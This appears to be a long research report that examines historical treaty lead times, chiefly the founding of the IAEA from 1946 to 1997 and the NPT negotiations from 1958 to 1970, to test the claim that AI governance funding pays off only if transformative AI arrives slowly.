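# How long treaties and regulatory institutions take, and what this implies for funding AI governance

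## The claim, and how a treaty's lead time is counted

AI governance means making rules for artificial intelligence and setting up the bodies that apply them. The rules include company policies, technical standards, national laws and treaties between states. Foundations and governments fund this work, much of which is aimed at institutions that do not exist yet.

People who plan such institutions often model them on four older ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans poison gas and its production, and the Montreal Protocol phased out industrial gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Each took years to establish, and some took decades.

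Some people conclude from this record that money spent on AI governance now pays off only in a slow world, where transformative AI takes a decade or more to arrive. (Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress; forecasters set the threshold in different places.) They reason that treaties take a decade or more, so in a fast world, where transformative AI arrives within a few years, the treaty would come too late and the money would have bought nothing. A funder who believed this and expected a fast world would fund something else.

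### What the claim assumes

Besides a forecast of when AI arrives, the argument needs four premises, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

The claim assumes that the four precedents are typical. They are well-known treaties, which makes them a poor sample, and they leave out every proposal that failed. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, collected data on the negotiation of 168 multilateral agreements and found that the length of the talks depended on the subject and on who made the first proposal. When an intergovernmental organisation made it, talks on security ran longer and talks on other subjects ran shorter. An AI treaty could count as a security matter or a trade matter, so even this larger sample gives no single figure to expect. *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research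 (UNIDIR), reports that new binding agreements are becoming harder to negotiate. If that is right, the old treaties may be too optimistic a guide.

The claim also requires AI agreements to resemble the precedents, and some drafts do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, has drafted an agreement in fifteen articles. According to its *Summary* (2026), MIRI modelled the central prohibition on Article I of the NPT. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, offers the IAEA's methods of checking as a model for AI. But an agreement that borrows a treaty's wording won't necessarily take the same amount of time. The proposals cited in the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also include a multinational consortium and a scheme for AI developers to coordinate pauses depending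 on evaluation results, which would not need a parliament's approval if it were an arrangement among a few companies.

The word "only" in the strong claim also assumes that governance work has no residual value, which is whatever the work is still worth if transformative AI arrives before the treaty does. That is a lot to assume, because a government might use the draft texts, trained specialists and inspection methods for some other purpose.

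Finally, the claim requires that nobody can shorten the lead time, the years between starting work on a treaty or institution and its having an effect. There is some evidence against this. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, that bargaining lasted twice as long for those with no expiry date as for those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Negotiators might therefore save time by accepting a treaty that lapses after, say, five years. But the finding is a correlation, and states may well put expiry dates on matters that are easier to agree on anyway. A more basic problem with treating the lead time as fixed is that much of what a funder can buy, such as a worked-out inspection method or a draft ready for delegates to amend, is meant to shorten it.

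If governance work has any residual value when AI comes quickly, the strong claim has to be weakened to say that the work does *more* good if AI comes slowly. Suppose a funder gives a slow world a 30% chance, and a grant would do 10 units of good there. If the grant does no good in a fast world, as the strong claim implies, its expected value is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. If it does 2 units of good in a fast world, its expected value is 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 units, nearly a third of which comes from fast worlds. Even if the strong claim is true, the grant may be worth making, because 3 units may be more than the next best grant would achieve.

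### Who argues something like it

Even the writers who come closest to the strong claim don't fully make it. In the forum post *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos (simeon_c, 2022) asked what people should do differently if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software as capable as people across most mental work, arrived before 2030. He was responding to Miles Brundage, who had argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* that the right actions hardly depend on the date. Campos thought they did if the dates were more than a couple of years apart. He gave a 70% probability that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI arrived before 2030. He reasoned that governments are slow and that advocates must first shift public opinion far enough, which would probably take more than seven years in the United States.

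Campos's 70% concerns strong national policy, and by "strong" he meant measures such as forcing laboratories to keep their most advanced models cut off from outside networks during training. Much weaker policies could still do some good. He has a separate entry for coordination among many actors, "Beware of large-scale coordination efforts (80%)". His notes explain that the 80% is his confidence that this warning matters more if AGI comes before 2030 than if it comes after, not the probability that coordination fails. He called all his estimates provisional and expected to revise many of them.

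His next piece of advice runs against the strong claim. He writes that because coordination is slow, anyone whose plan for a pre-2030 world depends on it should begin within the next few years and start building coalitions at once. A long lead time with a near deadline is a reason to hurry, as long as the project can still finish. The lead time also bears on the "now" in the claim. If a treaty needs ten years, work begun today finishes in year 10, and work begun five years from now finishes in year 15. Either start is early enough if AI arrives in year 30. The advantage of paying today instead of in five years therefore comes from cases where AI arrives between year 10 and year 15, and those are not the slowest cases.

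A reader, alexrjl, objected that nobody should plan around a single date when the uncertainty is so large, and that people should reason from a spread of probabilities over years. Campos agreed about large funders, and wanted them to hedge, for instance by funding AI safety work in China, which he expected to matter more on long timelines. But he thought optimising over the whole spread would take too much effort for one person or organisation, and that they would do better to aim to finish their own part by a chosen year.

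Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, is more cautious about treaties in particular. One reason he gives for focusing on longer timelines is "serial dependencies": some work may succeed only over a long period because many steps have to happen in sequence. Extra staff do little to speed up such work, since legislators cannot vote until negotiators have finished. He offers only a tentative example, "some types of international agreements, perhaps". He also expects policy work inside AI companies to matter even on very short timelines and US government policy to matter on nearly all of them, while Chinese domestic policy and the policy of middle powers matter more on medium and long ones.

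Delaney leans towards shorter timelines and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. One of his reasons is that people who prepare for a short timeline can change plans if AI turns out slow, but people who prepare for a long one may have no time left to change. He makes an exception for work that needs many consecutive years and can't be rushed at the end, which would include treaties if they are serial in the way he suspects. Later, alongside the calculation, this report discusses Toby Ord's case for keeping timelines broad and the comparison of leverage (how much good a resource does in a given scenario, leaving aside the scenario's likelihood) in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026).

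The policy writer Anton Leicht puts the claim most bluntly in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, under the heading "AI Moves Fast, Treaties Don't". He thinks that national interests, political incentives and timing make it nearly impossible to set up meaningful international governance before powerful AI exists. Negotiations take a long time, and he expects governments to keep changing their minds about what AI is while they talk, which reopens what delegates had settled. He notes that the European Union's AI Act began as technical legislation on a marginal issue and almost failed once AI became politically prominent. If he is right, a slow world helps less than the strong claim implies, because longer negotiations leave room for more such changes.

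Leicht still wants people to write narrow, modular proposals in advance and keep them "in the drawer" for a summit that may run through the night. He expects agreements to come in a rush after a crisis has aligned the governments that matter, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need to continue it. Such proposals could help even if AI advances quickly, as long as the crisis comes before the worst harm and leaves time to act.

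### From the danger to the effect

All of these arguments use a number of years, which depends on what one counts. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a document's title generally makes no legal difference, so a "convention" or "protocol" can be as binding as a "treaty". Some lesser instruments, such as memoranda of understanding, do not require ratification, which is one of the slower steps.

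The longest way to count a treaty's lead time starts when scientists or officials recognise a danger. This date is imprecise, since someone has usually given an earlier warning that few people heeded. Later, a government or an international organisation makes the first official proposal. Formal negotiation may open soon afterwards, or only after years of argument about who should negotiate and where. When the delegates agree, they adopt a text, which fixes the wording but usually doesn't bind any state yet. A state that then signs, subject to ratification, promises in good faith not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join.

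A state joins a treaty by ratifying it, which means formally consenting to be bound, usually after its legislature has approved the treaty. The gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. The treaty enters into force, becoming legally binding on the states that have consented, once it meets the conditions set in its text. Typically a set number of states must have ratified it. Sometimes particular states must be among them, and sometimes a waiting period follows. This can take a long time even for an uncontroversial treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the rules for making treaties, was concluded in 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

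A treaty may be in force with nobody checking compliance. Verification means finding out, by inspection, measurement or records, whether a state does what it promised. According to UNIDIR, it also serves to deter cheating. A verification body is an organisation with the staff, equipment and legal right to do this. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook written with the verification research centre VERTIC, covers the legal instruments, institutions, operating procedures and technologies involved, all of which must be put in place. The treaty's intended effect, such as the destruction of the last declared stockpile, comes later still.

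The stages can overlap or happen in a different order. States may agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and the IAEA was already operating when the NPT gave it its best-known task. A framework convention sets general duties and a procedure for adding binding limits in later protocols, so some stages happen twice, usually faster the second time.

The measured length of a treaty process depends on which stages are chosen as its start and end, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers show in year 0 that a certain way of training AI systems is dangerous. A government proposes a ban in year 6, and formal talks open in year 8. Delegates agree on a text in year 11, enough states have ratified it for it to take effect by year 14, and inspectors are working by year 16. In year 20 the last country known to use the method gives it up. The table gives the length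 in years for each choice of start and end.

| Counting from | To an agreed text | To entry into force | To working verification | To the intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the danger (year 0) | 11 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| First official proposal (year 6) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Start of formal negotiation (year 8) | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

A historian could truthfully say that this treaty took three years or twenty, depending on when the count starts and ends. Simonelli counted from the first written proposal to signature, which leaves out the years of warning beforehand and the years of ratification afterwards.

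Suppose transformative AI is nine years away. Five of the twelve figures are below nine, but a funder can't tell which of the twelve applies without knowing where governments stand today and which stage the treaty must reach to be effective. If talks are about to open and the treaty needs inspectors at work to be effective, the figure is eight years, and the treaty is ready a year early. If researchers have only just recognised the danger, the figure is sixteen years, and the treaty is seven years late.

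The twenty-year figure overstates the remaining wait when experts recognised the danger long ago, because some of those years have already passed. The three-year figure understates it, because it leaves out the time needed to get governments to negotiate, which advocacy money often goes towards. In the example, a grant that pays for the first draft in year 3 comes eleven years before the treaty is in force and thirteen years before inspections are working.

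The end of the count also needs care, because the deadline depends on the agreement's purpose and is not always the arrival of transformative AI. An agreement to prevent a race may be needed some years earlier, before companies or governments commit themselves to one. A ban on a training method must take effect before anyone completes the system it is meant to prevent. An agreement on how countries use transformative AI, or share what it produces, could come into force after the technology arrives and still achieve much of its purpose.

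## The International Atomic Energy Agency, 1946–1997

The IAEA took longer to start inspections than the two years in the invented example above. Its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force in July 1957, and its inspectors first visited a reactor in 1962. The agency had no standard rules for checking a country's whole civilian nuclear programme until 1971. *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Fischer 1997) describes the delay in detail. David Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and worked at the agency from 1957 to 1981. The agency published his book, but he writes openly about the agency's early failures.

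### The Baruch Plan

Governments first tried to put atomic energy under international control in 1946. In January the UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, created a commission to propose how. In March a committee advising the American Secretary of State reported that inspection alone would not be enough if national governments ran their own nuclear industries. It wanted an international authority to own or operate every plant that could produce dangerous amounts of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs.

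Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, put a version of this plan to the commission on 14 June. He added that the authority should be able to punish violators and that no great power should have a veto over its decisions. The United States would keep its bombs until the authority was working effectively. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states first outlaw nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its industry while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

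Fischer thinks Stalin would never have accepted such a transfer of power to an international body, and nor would the rulers of many other countries. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered his scientists to catch up with the American bomb at all costs. Congress passed the McMahon Act within weeks of Baruch's speech. It barred the exchange of information even on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed, so the government could hardly have handed over its weapons without another law. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered a system of national reports and inspections similar to the one in the NPT twenty years later, except that it would also have covered the American and Soviet programmes. The United States and its allies rejected it as inadequate. The commission gave up at the end of 1949, after 200 sessions.

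The delegates had two opposed proposals within a week, and three more years of meetings did not bring the two sides closer. Funding better drafting would probably have achieved little, because neither great power wanted an agreement on terms the other could accept.

### From a speech to a Statute

The American monopoly on the bomb ended when the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. By 1953 American companies also feared losing the market for civilian reactors. On 8 December 1953, nine months after Stalin's death, President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissile material to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. He hoped that these contributions would slowly shrink the arsenals. He also wanted to avoid the failure of Baruch's plan, and said a great virtue of his own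 was that governments could begin without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection.

Soviet diplomats dismissed the idea at first. Their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that it would spread bomb material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to the US Secretary of State that Molotov understood the technical point better than the Secretary did. In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet government that it would go ahead regardless. From early 1955 the United States worked on a draft with Britain, France and five uranium producers: Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and, later, Portugal.

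The Soviet Union agreed to join the talks in July 1955. In February 1956 it joined the negotiating group along with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and the group, now twelve countries, agreed on the text of the Statute in eight weeks. Delegates from 82 states met in New York in September 1956 and approved the Statute on 23 October with few changes. It entered into force on 29 July 1957, once 26 states had ratified it.

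The delegates argued hardest over safeguards, the agency's system of accounts and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The American delegation wanted inspectors to have access at all times to every place, record and person connected with the material. India led the opposition, and its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to a clause that allowed the agency to demand custody of surplus plutonium. He thought it would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries that accepted the agency's help. India also complained that safeguards would follow nuclear material through every later use, so a country that once asked for help would never be free of inspectors. French and Swiss delegates found a compromise on the plutonium clause, and India secured a phrase limiting the agency's rights to whatever was relevant to the particular project.

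These disputes did not always follow Cold War lines. Elisabeth Roehrlich's *The Cold War, the developing world*, which draws on archives in several countries, found that American and Soviet negotiators at times understood each other strikingly well. Uranium producers and the future recipients of aid often formed rival blocs, and many developing countries warned against "atomic colonialism".

Thailand, evidently prompted by the Americans, proposed a late and seemingly minor addition that would let the agency apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Some delegates thought this naive, believing that no sensible government would invite inspectors in. The conference accepted it anyway, and about fifteen years later it became a legal basis for inspections under the NPT.

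*The Creation of the IAEA*, by historians at the University of Vienna, calls the four years of negotiation "an incredible feat" for a world split into opposing blocs. But the Statute gave member states only one legal duty, to pay their share of the costs, and they had to admit inspectors only if they received help through the agency. The negotiators probably agreed so quickly because they had put off most of the question that defeated the Baruch Plan.

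### What the agency could do in 1957

In an earlier article, *Looking back* (1987), Fischer lists four tasks that Eisenhower intended for the agency and judges that, as of 1957, none of them was likely to be carried out soon.

- **Drawing down the American and Soviet stocks of fissile material** until neither side could launch a knock-out blow. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, and almost none of it ever reached Vienna.
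- **Distributing this material for peaceful uses**, above all to countries short of electricity. Competitive nuclear power was still many years away, and nuclear material, which Eisenhower had presumed scarce, was in glut.
- **Applying safeguards.** The agency had no rules for inspections and nothing to inspect, and this remained so for several more years.
- **Acting as the world's clearing house for nuclear knowledge.** A UN conference in Geneva had already laid most of the secrets bare in 1955.

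The agency had political disputes as well as poor prospects. The Board of Governors, an executive body of 23 states, met 84 times between October 1957 and the end of June 1958. It held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first staff for a safeguards division, which India and the Soviet Union opposed. The Soviet government also resented the Director General, Sterling Cole, a former American congressman whom the United States had insisted on appointing.

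The United States, the agency's chief patron, then undercut it. It preferred to supply reactors and fuel under its own agreements with individual countries, and had signed 42 by the end of 1959. In 1958 it also agreed to rely on inspections by EURATOM, a new nuclear body of six Western European states, rather than by the IAEA. Cole protested by telegram to Eisenhower, and the American governor on the Board warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The decision kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to want an inspection system, which was to keep watch on West Germany.

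EURATOM's record suggests how long a safeguards system takes to build when governments want one. Its treaty entered into force in January 1958, and according to Fischer, it was applying a comprehensive set of safeguards by that June. Its task was easier than the IAEA's because its members were allies and would be checking one another. Still, both bodies based their inspection rights on the same American model, so most of the IAEA's delay looks political rather than technical.

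In the meantime the agency's staff took on other work. They arranged fellowships and training, promoted radioisotopes in medicine and farming, began drafting safety standards and set up a laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. By the end of Cole's term in 1961, observers were asking whether governments had needed a new agency for this work, since older UN bodies could have provided many of the same services.

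### The first rules and the first inspection

Canada and Japan broke the deadlock over safeguards. Canada in effect donated three tons of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and the two governments asked the IAEA to safeguard it, partly to force the Board to deal with a real case. In January 1959 the Board approved rules for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

Negotiating special rules for every shipment would have been slow, so the Board drew up general ones and adopted them in January 1961 over Indian and Soviet opposition. They covered reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, which in practice meant research reactors. A separate document, approved that June, governed the inspectors' conduct. A state could refuse any inspector the agency proposed. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit, including the inspectors' names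 and what they wished to see, and the state could set their route and send its own officials with them. Fischer recalls that many governments were shocked by the idea of foreigners inspecting their most advanced research. The nuclear powers, the EURATOM countries and the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe were exempt.

In 1962 inspectors made their first visit and verified the design of NORA, a research reactor in Norway that produced practically no power. Gunnar Randers, the director of Norway's atomic energy institute, had chaired the committee that worked out the 1961 rules. Also in 1962, the United States opened four reactors so that the agency could test its procedures on different kinds of plants. These inspections could not have caught a state making a bomb, but they gave the staff some practice.

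### The convergence of 1963

Soviet officials had described safeguards as a spider's web woven by capitalists to throttle nuclear progress in developing countries. In June 1963 the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend the rules to reactors of every size. He surprised the Board by saying that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, the longtime French governor, attributed the change mainly to the thaw that followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. China may also have played a part. Before the two countries became enemies, Soviet experts had helped Chinese engineers to build a bomb, and Khrushchev claimed that his government had stopped the shipment of a prototype only at the last moment. Fischer accepts that both mattered but has "no doubt" that the underlying cause was Soviet concern about West Germany's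 emerging nuclear programme.

Distrust of West Germany can't by itself explain why the Soviet Union changed its position when it did. The Soviet Union distrusted West Germany just as much in 1958, when it opposed safeguards, and in 1963 EURATOM was still keeping IAEA inspectors out of the country. But by 1963 there was more to gain from a general system. France had tested a bomb in 1960, NATO members were discussing a shared nuclear force, and there were rumours that West Germany and Italy might acquire weapons. After the missile crisis, both superpowers were also looking for common ground on nuclear arms. The Soviet Union probably changed its position because it feared West Germany, and the crisis probably gave it the occasion to do so. This is an inference, based partly on Khrushchev's own testimony, and Fischer warns that he was not always reliable.

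Once workable rules seemed likely, the United States began to insist on IAEA safeguards in its new and renewed agreements with countries outside EURATOM. Every partner except Japan objected at first, apparently because they preferred American inspectors they knew to strangers who might come from a hostile country, but they still needed American supplies.

### From single plants to whole countries

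With both superpowers in favour, the Board could replace the 1961 rules, which were so convoluted that few people beyond their drafters understood them. A working group, again under Randers, finished a new system within a year, and the agency's member states endorsed it unanimously in September 1965. Inspectors could now visit reactors of any size. The Board extended the system to plants that recover plutonium from used fuel in 1966 and to plants that make fuel in 1968. But inspectors could still see only the plants and material covered by a particular agreement, so a state could run an uninspected reactor beside an inspected one.

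The number of inspected plants grew quickly. In mid-1964 the agency had agreements with 11 states covering 36 reactors, and by mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states covering 78 reactors. In 1967 ten inspectors tested their methods at a plant in West Valley, New York, while it reprocessed ten tons of used fuel. They could account for all but 0.3% of the nuclear material.

The NPT entered into force in March 1970 and obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. It set a tight timetable for each of them to conclude an agreement with the IAEA, so the Board formed a committee, open to every member state, to say what the agreements should contain. The committee began work in June 1970 and finished in March 1971. Under its model, a state accounts for all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and inspectors check those accounts with measurements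 of their own. The United States, the Soviet Union and Canada pressed for wide rights of access, but the EURATOM countries won a limit on routine inspections. Inspectors would check material only where the state had declared it, and only at agreed "strategic points" in each plant. The agency needed grounds for suspicion before it could seek a special inspection elsewhere.

Inspections under the model agreement started at different times in different countries. West Germany and the other EURATOM members without nuclear weapons would not ratify the NPT until they knew what inspections they were accepting. Their agreement entered into force in February 1977 and Japan's in December of that year, two decades after the Statute.

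The committee worked fast partly because the agency's staff had already drafted a model agreement based on the existing rules and rehearsed the negotiation with Finland, which was eager to sign. Fischer writes that applying the 1965 system did much to equip the agency for its work under the NPT. But most of this experience dates from after 1962, as do the main technical ideas. Outside experts helped work out between 1967 and 1969 how to track material through a country's whole nuclear industry, and a research centre at Karlsruhe in West Germany supplied many of the concepts.

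The agency came out of its idle years with a legal mandate, a small safeguards division, a first set of rules and a Board with experience of voting on such rules. Its inspection system was unfinished, but when the superpowers reached agreement in 1963, nobody had to found an organisation before acting on it. Comprehensive new rules replaced the old ones in about two years. Governments benefited from having a standing agency again in 1986, when they used it to conclude two conventions after the Chernobyl accident.

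### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972, and inspectors visited twice a year. At the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad, they checked reactors at one end of a very large site. A high earth bank hid much of the rest, where Iraqi scientists carried out important parts of a secret weapons programme. Fischer doubts that more inquisitive inspectors would have learnt much, because only a low flight over the site would have revealed the scale of the work. The 1971 rules sent inspectors to places that a state had declared, and Iraq had not declared the hidden part of the site.

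Early in 1991, around the time of Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, an Iraqi scientist defected and claimed that his country was enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned. The claim seemed incredible. In April the UN Security Council gave the IAEA a mandate to deal with Iraq's nuclear activities, and in August the Council demanded full disclosure of the programme. Because Iraq had lost the war, the inspectors now had powers that no ordinary safeguards agreement conferred.

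Reports in 1995 revealed a weakness in the treatment of declared material too. During the war Iraq had apparently planned to wait for an inspection, seize the highly enriched uranium that had just been checked, and make a single bomb before the inspectors returned. Fischer finds the plan implausible for several reasons, but it exposed a flaw in how the agency scheduled its visits. The schedule depended on the amount of material in each reactor rather than the total in the country, all of which a government in a hurry would use.

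Fischer notes that governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the agency at a distance until something went badly wrong, and then to give it a larger role. Iraq fits this pattern. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to existing safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must report far more than its stocks of nuclear material, including its trade in specified nuclear equipment, its nuclear research and its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors may make short-notice visits to places where the state has declared no nuclear material, and may take environmental samples that can reveal hidden work. Each government decides whether to accept the protocol, so inspectors gained these rights in a country only once its own protocol was in force.

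## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958–1970

Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in October 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in March 1970, eleven years and four months later. For most of that time nobody was seriously drafting it, because the American and Soviet governments could not agree on whether NATO countries might share control of American nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive (2019), negotiators then settled the treaty's substance in about seventeen months, between August 1966 and January 1968.

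### Ireland's resolutions

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and France was close to having them. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, expected no early agreement on disarmament but thought governments might at least stop the number of nuclear states from growing. On 17 October he suggested that, for as long as countries suspended nuclear tests, the nuclear powers would voluntarily stop supplying the weapons to others, and the other states would voluntarily not develop any. This account comes from Mervyn O'Driscoll's *The Aiken Factor* (Wilson Center), which draws on the Irish archives.

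He found so little support that he withdrew the draft and asked for a vote on a single paragraph, which merely recognised that more nuclear states would be bad for peace and disarmament. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted for it. Western-aligned countries abstained because NATO governments feared it would threaten "nuclear sharing", the American policy of giving allies some part in the alliance's nuclear forces. The policy was meant to restore confidence in American protection, which the Soviet launch of Sputnik had shaken in 1957.

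Aiken tried again each year, and the General Assembly passed resolutions on temporary or voluntary measures in 1959 and 1960. The new Kennedy administration gave him an opportunity in 1961. According to a cable to the State Department (1961), the American representative told NATO's council on 11 October that his government would vote for the Irish text if Ireland accepted some amendments. Two weeks later, according to another State Department cable, Belgium was still leading the opposition and predicting serious trouble in its own parliament.

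The Irish diplomats worded their text to avoid the question of nuclear sharing. On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly adopted it as Resolution 1665 by acclamation, which got round French objections. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *History of the nuclear non-proliferation regime* says the United States and its allies abstained, but the Irish records and the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* both describe a unanimous decision. The resolution called for a treaty under which nuclear states would not give others control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and states without the weapons would agree not to receive or manufacture them.

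Those undertakings are the core of the NPT's first two articles. A small country with a persistent minister and a few diplomats had won acceptance for them in three years, despite complaints in its parliament that such matters belonged to the great powers. But the resolution had won unanimous support by leaving out the dispute over NATO, which governments could not leave out of a binding treaty.

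### The NATO fleet

The General Assembly referred the matter to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. Neither government submitted a draft treaty for three years and eight months.

The main obstacle to the treaty was a plan for a Multilateral Force, a fleet carrying nuclear missiles that NATO countries would crew and operate together. The Kennedy administration wanted it chiefly to give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions without a bomb of its own. Soviet officials would not accept any West German share in the control of nuclear weapons. A treaty banning the transfer of nuclear weapons would have to either allow or forbid the fleet, so the two sides could not finish it until they had settled West Germany's nuclear role. Hal Brands's *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (2007) puts this conflict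 at the centre of the superpowers' talks.

*Into the Bargain* (Hunt 2013), a history based on archives in several countries, describes two failed attempts to agree on a treaty. In 1963 Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all worried that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons, and their governments discussed a treaty around the time they agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United States would not give up the proposed NATO nuclear fleet for it. In 1965 the United States submitted a draft treaty on 17 August and the Soviet Union submitted its own a month later, but they remained deadlocked over the articles on giving and acquiring weapons. That November the General Assembly adopted five principles for the treaty. One was that it should contain an acceptable balance of obligations between states with nuclear weapons and states without, which gave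 the smaller countries a standard to hold the superpowers to.

Historians disagree about when the deadlock ended. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers with commentary, says the fleet was becoming a non-issue by August 1965. Hunt dates President Johnson's decision to sacrifice it to late 1966. The later date seems better supported. Hunt finds the decision in the White House, while the Archive's collection relies mainly on State Department files and notes that the White House's side is largely missing. A State Department paper of February 1966 in the same collection still assumed that the allies would need some collective nuclear arrangement. The plan had certainly been failing for some time, since France had always opposed it and British support had disappeared.

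China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made delay look more dangerous because officials feared that India and Japan might follow. But Johnson did not act for two more years, and his advisory committee on the spread of nuclear weapons had little influence at first. In Hunt's account, the Vietnam War was the deciding factor. Polls showed that voters doubted Johnson's commitment to peace, and rivals such as Robert Kennedy were taking a more dovish line. Johnson's political advisers wanted a peace gesture before the 1966 congressional elections, and a treaty that the Soviet government could accept would provide one.

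The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman trace the superpowers' cooperation to French policy in NATO and the Soviet quarrel with China. Discussing their argument in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the approach of nuclear parity, which pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe. These deeper causes could explain why both governments wanted a treaty by the mid-1960s, but Hunt's explanation better accounts for the timing.

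In place of the fleet, West Germany got a seat in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discussed nuclear strategy. It also kept an arrangement under which the United States held custody of its warheads but would give them to West German forces if war broke out. In January 1967 William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, assured the West German ambassador that the treaty would permit whatever it did not prohibit, but he preferred not to draw Soviet attention to this.

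The settlement was close to what the Irish government had believed possible since 1961, when it held that Resolution 1665 allowed NATO nuclear sharing as long as the nuclear states kept control. The formula had therefore been available for about five years when Johnson gave up the fleet and the Soviet government decided to tolerate NATO's other sharing arrangements, which made it usable. Public opinion apparently contributed to Johnson's decision, though voters were unhappy about Vietnam, not the spread of nuclear weapons.

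### The blank article

Foster told guests at a Fourth of July party in Geneva in 1967 that disarmament was "the slowest-moving enterprise on Earth". On 24 August, the American and Soviet delegations separately submitted identical drafts of the treaty that left Article III, on inspections, blank.

The EURATOM countries had their own inspectors and saw no need to admit IAEA inspectors as well. The Soviet government at first opposed any inspection article, then agreed to one on condition that it covered the EURATOM countries, which all belonged to NATO and which the Soviets suspected of wanting to inspect themselves. American officials began looking for a compromise in January 1967 and took a year to find one that both sides would accept.

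The version they gave the Soviet delegation in early November required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, concluded either alone or with other states. EURATOM could therefore negotiate as a group and keep its inspectors, but the IAEA would still have to satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material. Soviet leaders took the proposal as an ultimatum. Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet diplomat, complained to American officials that a technical question now had to be settled by the Politburo, which was mainly concerned with politics. He also thought only a month or two remained, because the countries without nuclear weapons were uniting against both superpowers.

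In mid-January 1968, after American officials had said they could make no further concessions, the Soviet government accepted the November text, and on 18 January the two delegations submitted a complete treaty. The American officials concluded that Soviet leaders, who had once seen the treaty mostly as a restraint on West Germany, had come to worry about other countries too, probably because of China's nuclear tests and the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Hunt attributes part of the delay to Johnson's unwillingness to aggravate the divisions in West German politics.

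Article III settled which states would be subject to IAEA inspection, but governments left how the inspections would work to an IAEA committee that met in 1970–71.

### What the states without the bomb got

The draft of August 1967 would have required most countries to give up nuclear weapons permanently and offered them little in return. It mentioned disarmament only in general terms, in the preamble. Mexico then proposed four more articles, which became Articles IV to VII. Mexican diplomats had some authority on the subject because they had just led the negotiation of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from Latin America and opened for signature in February 1967.

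The Acronym Institute's *The NPT and Early RevCons* (2000) sets out the resulting bargain article by article. Nuclear states may not transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, or help others to make them (Article I). All other members promise not to receive, make or seek them (Article II) and accept the IAEA's safeguards (Article III). In return, every member has an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and a claim to cooperation in developing it (Article IV). The nuclear states were also to share the benefits of nuclear explosions for civil engineering, an idea since abandoned (Article V). All members must negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming (Article VI), and groups of states may set up regions free of nuclear weapons (Article VII).

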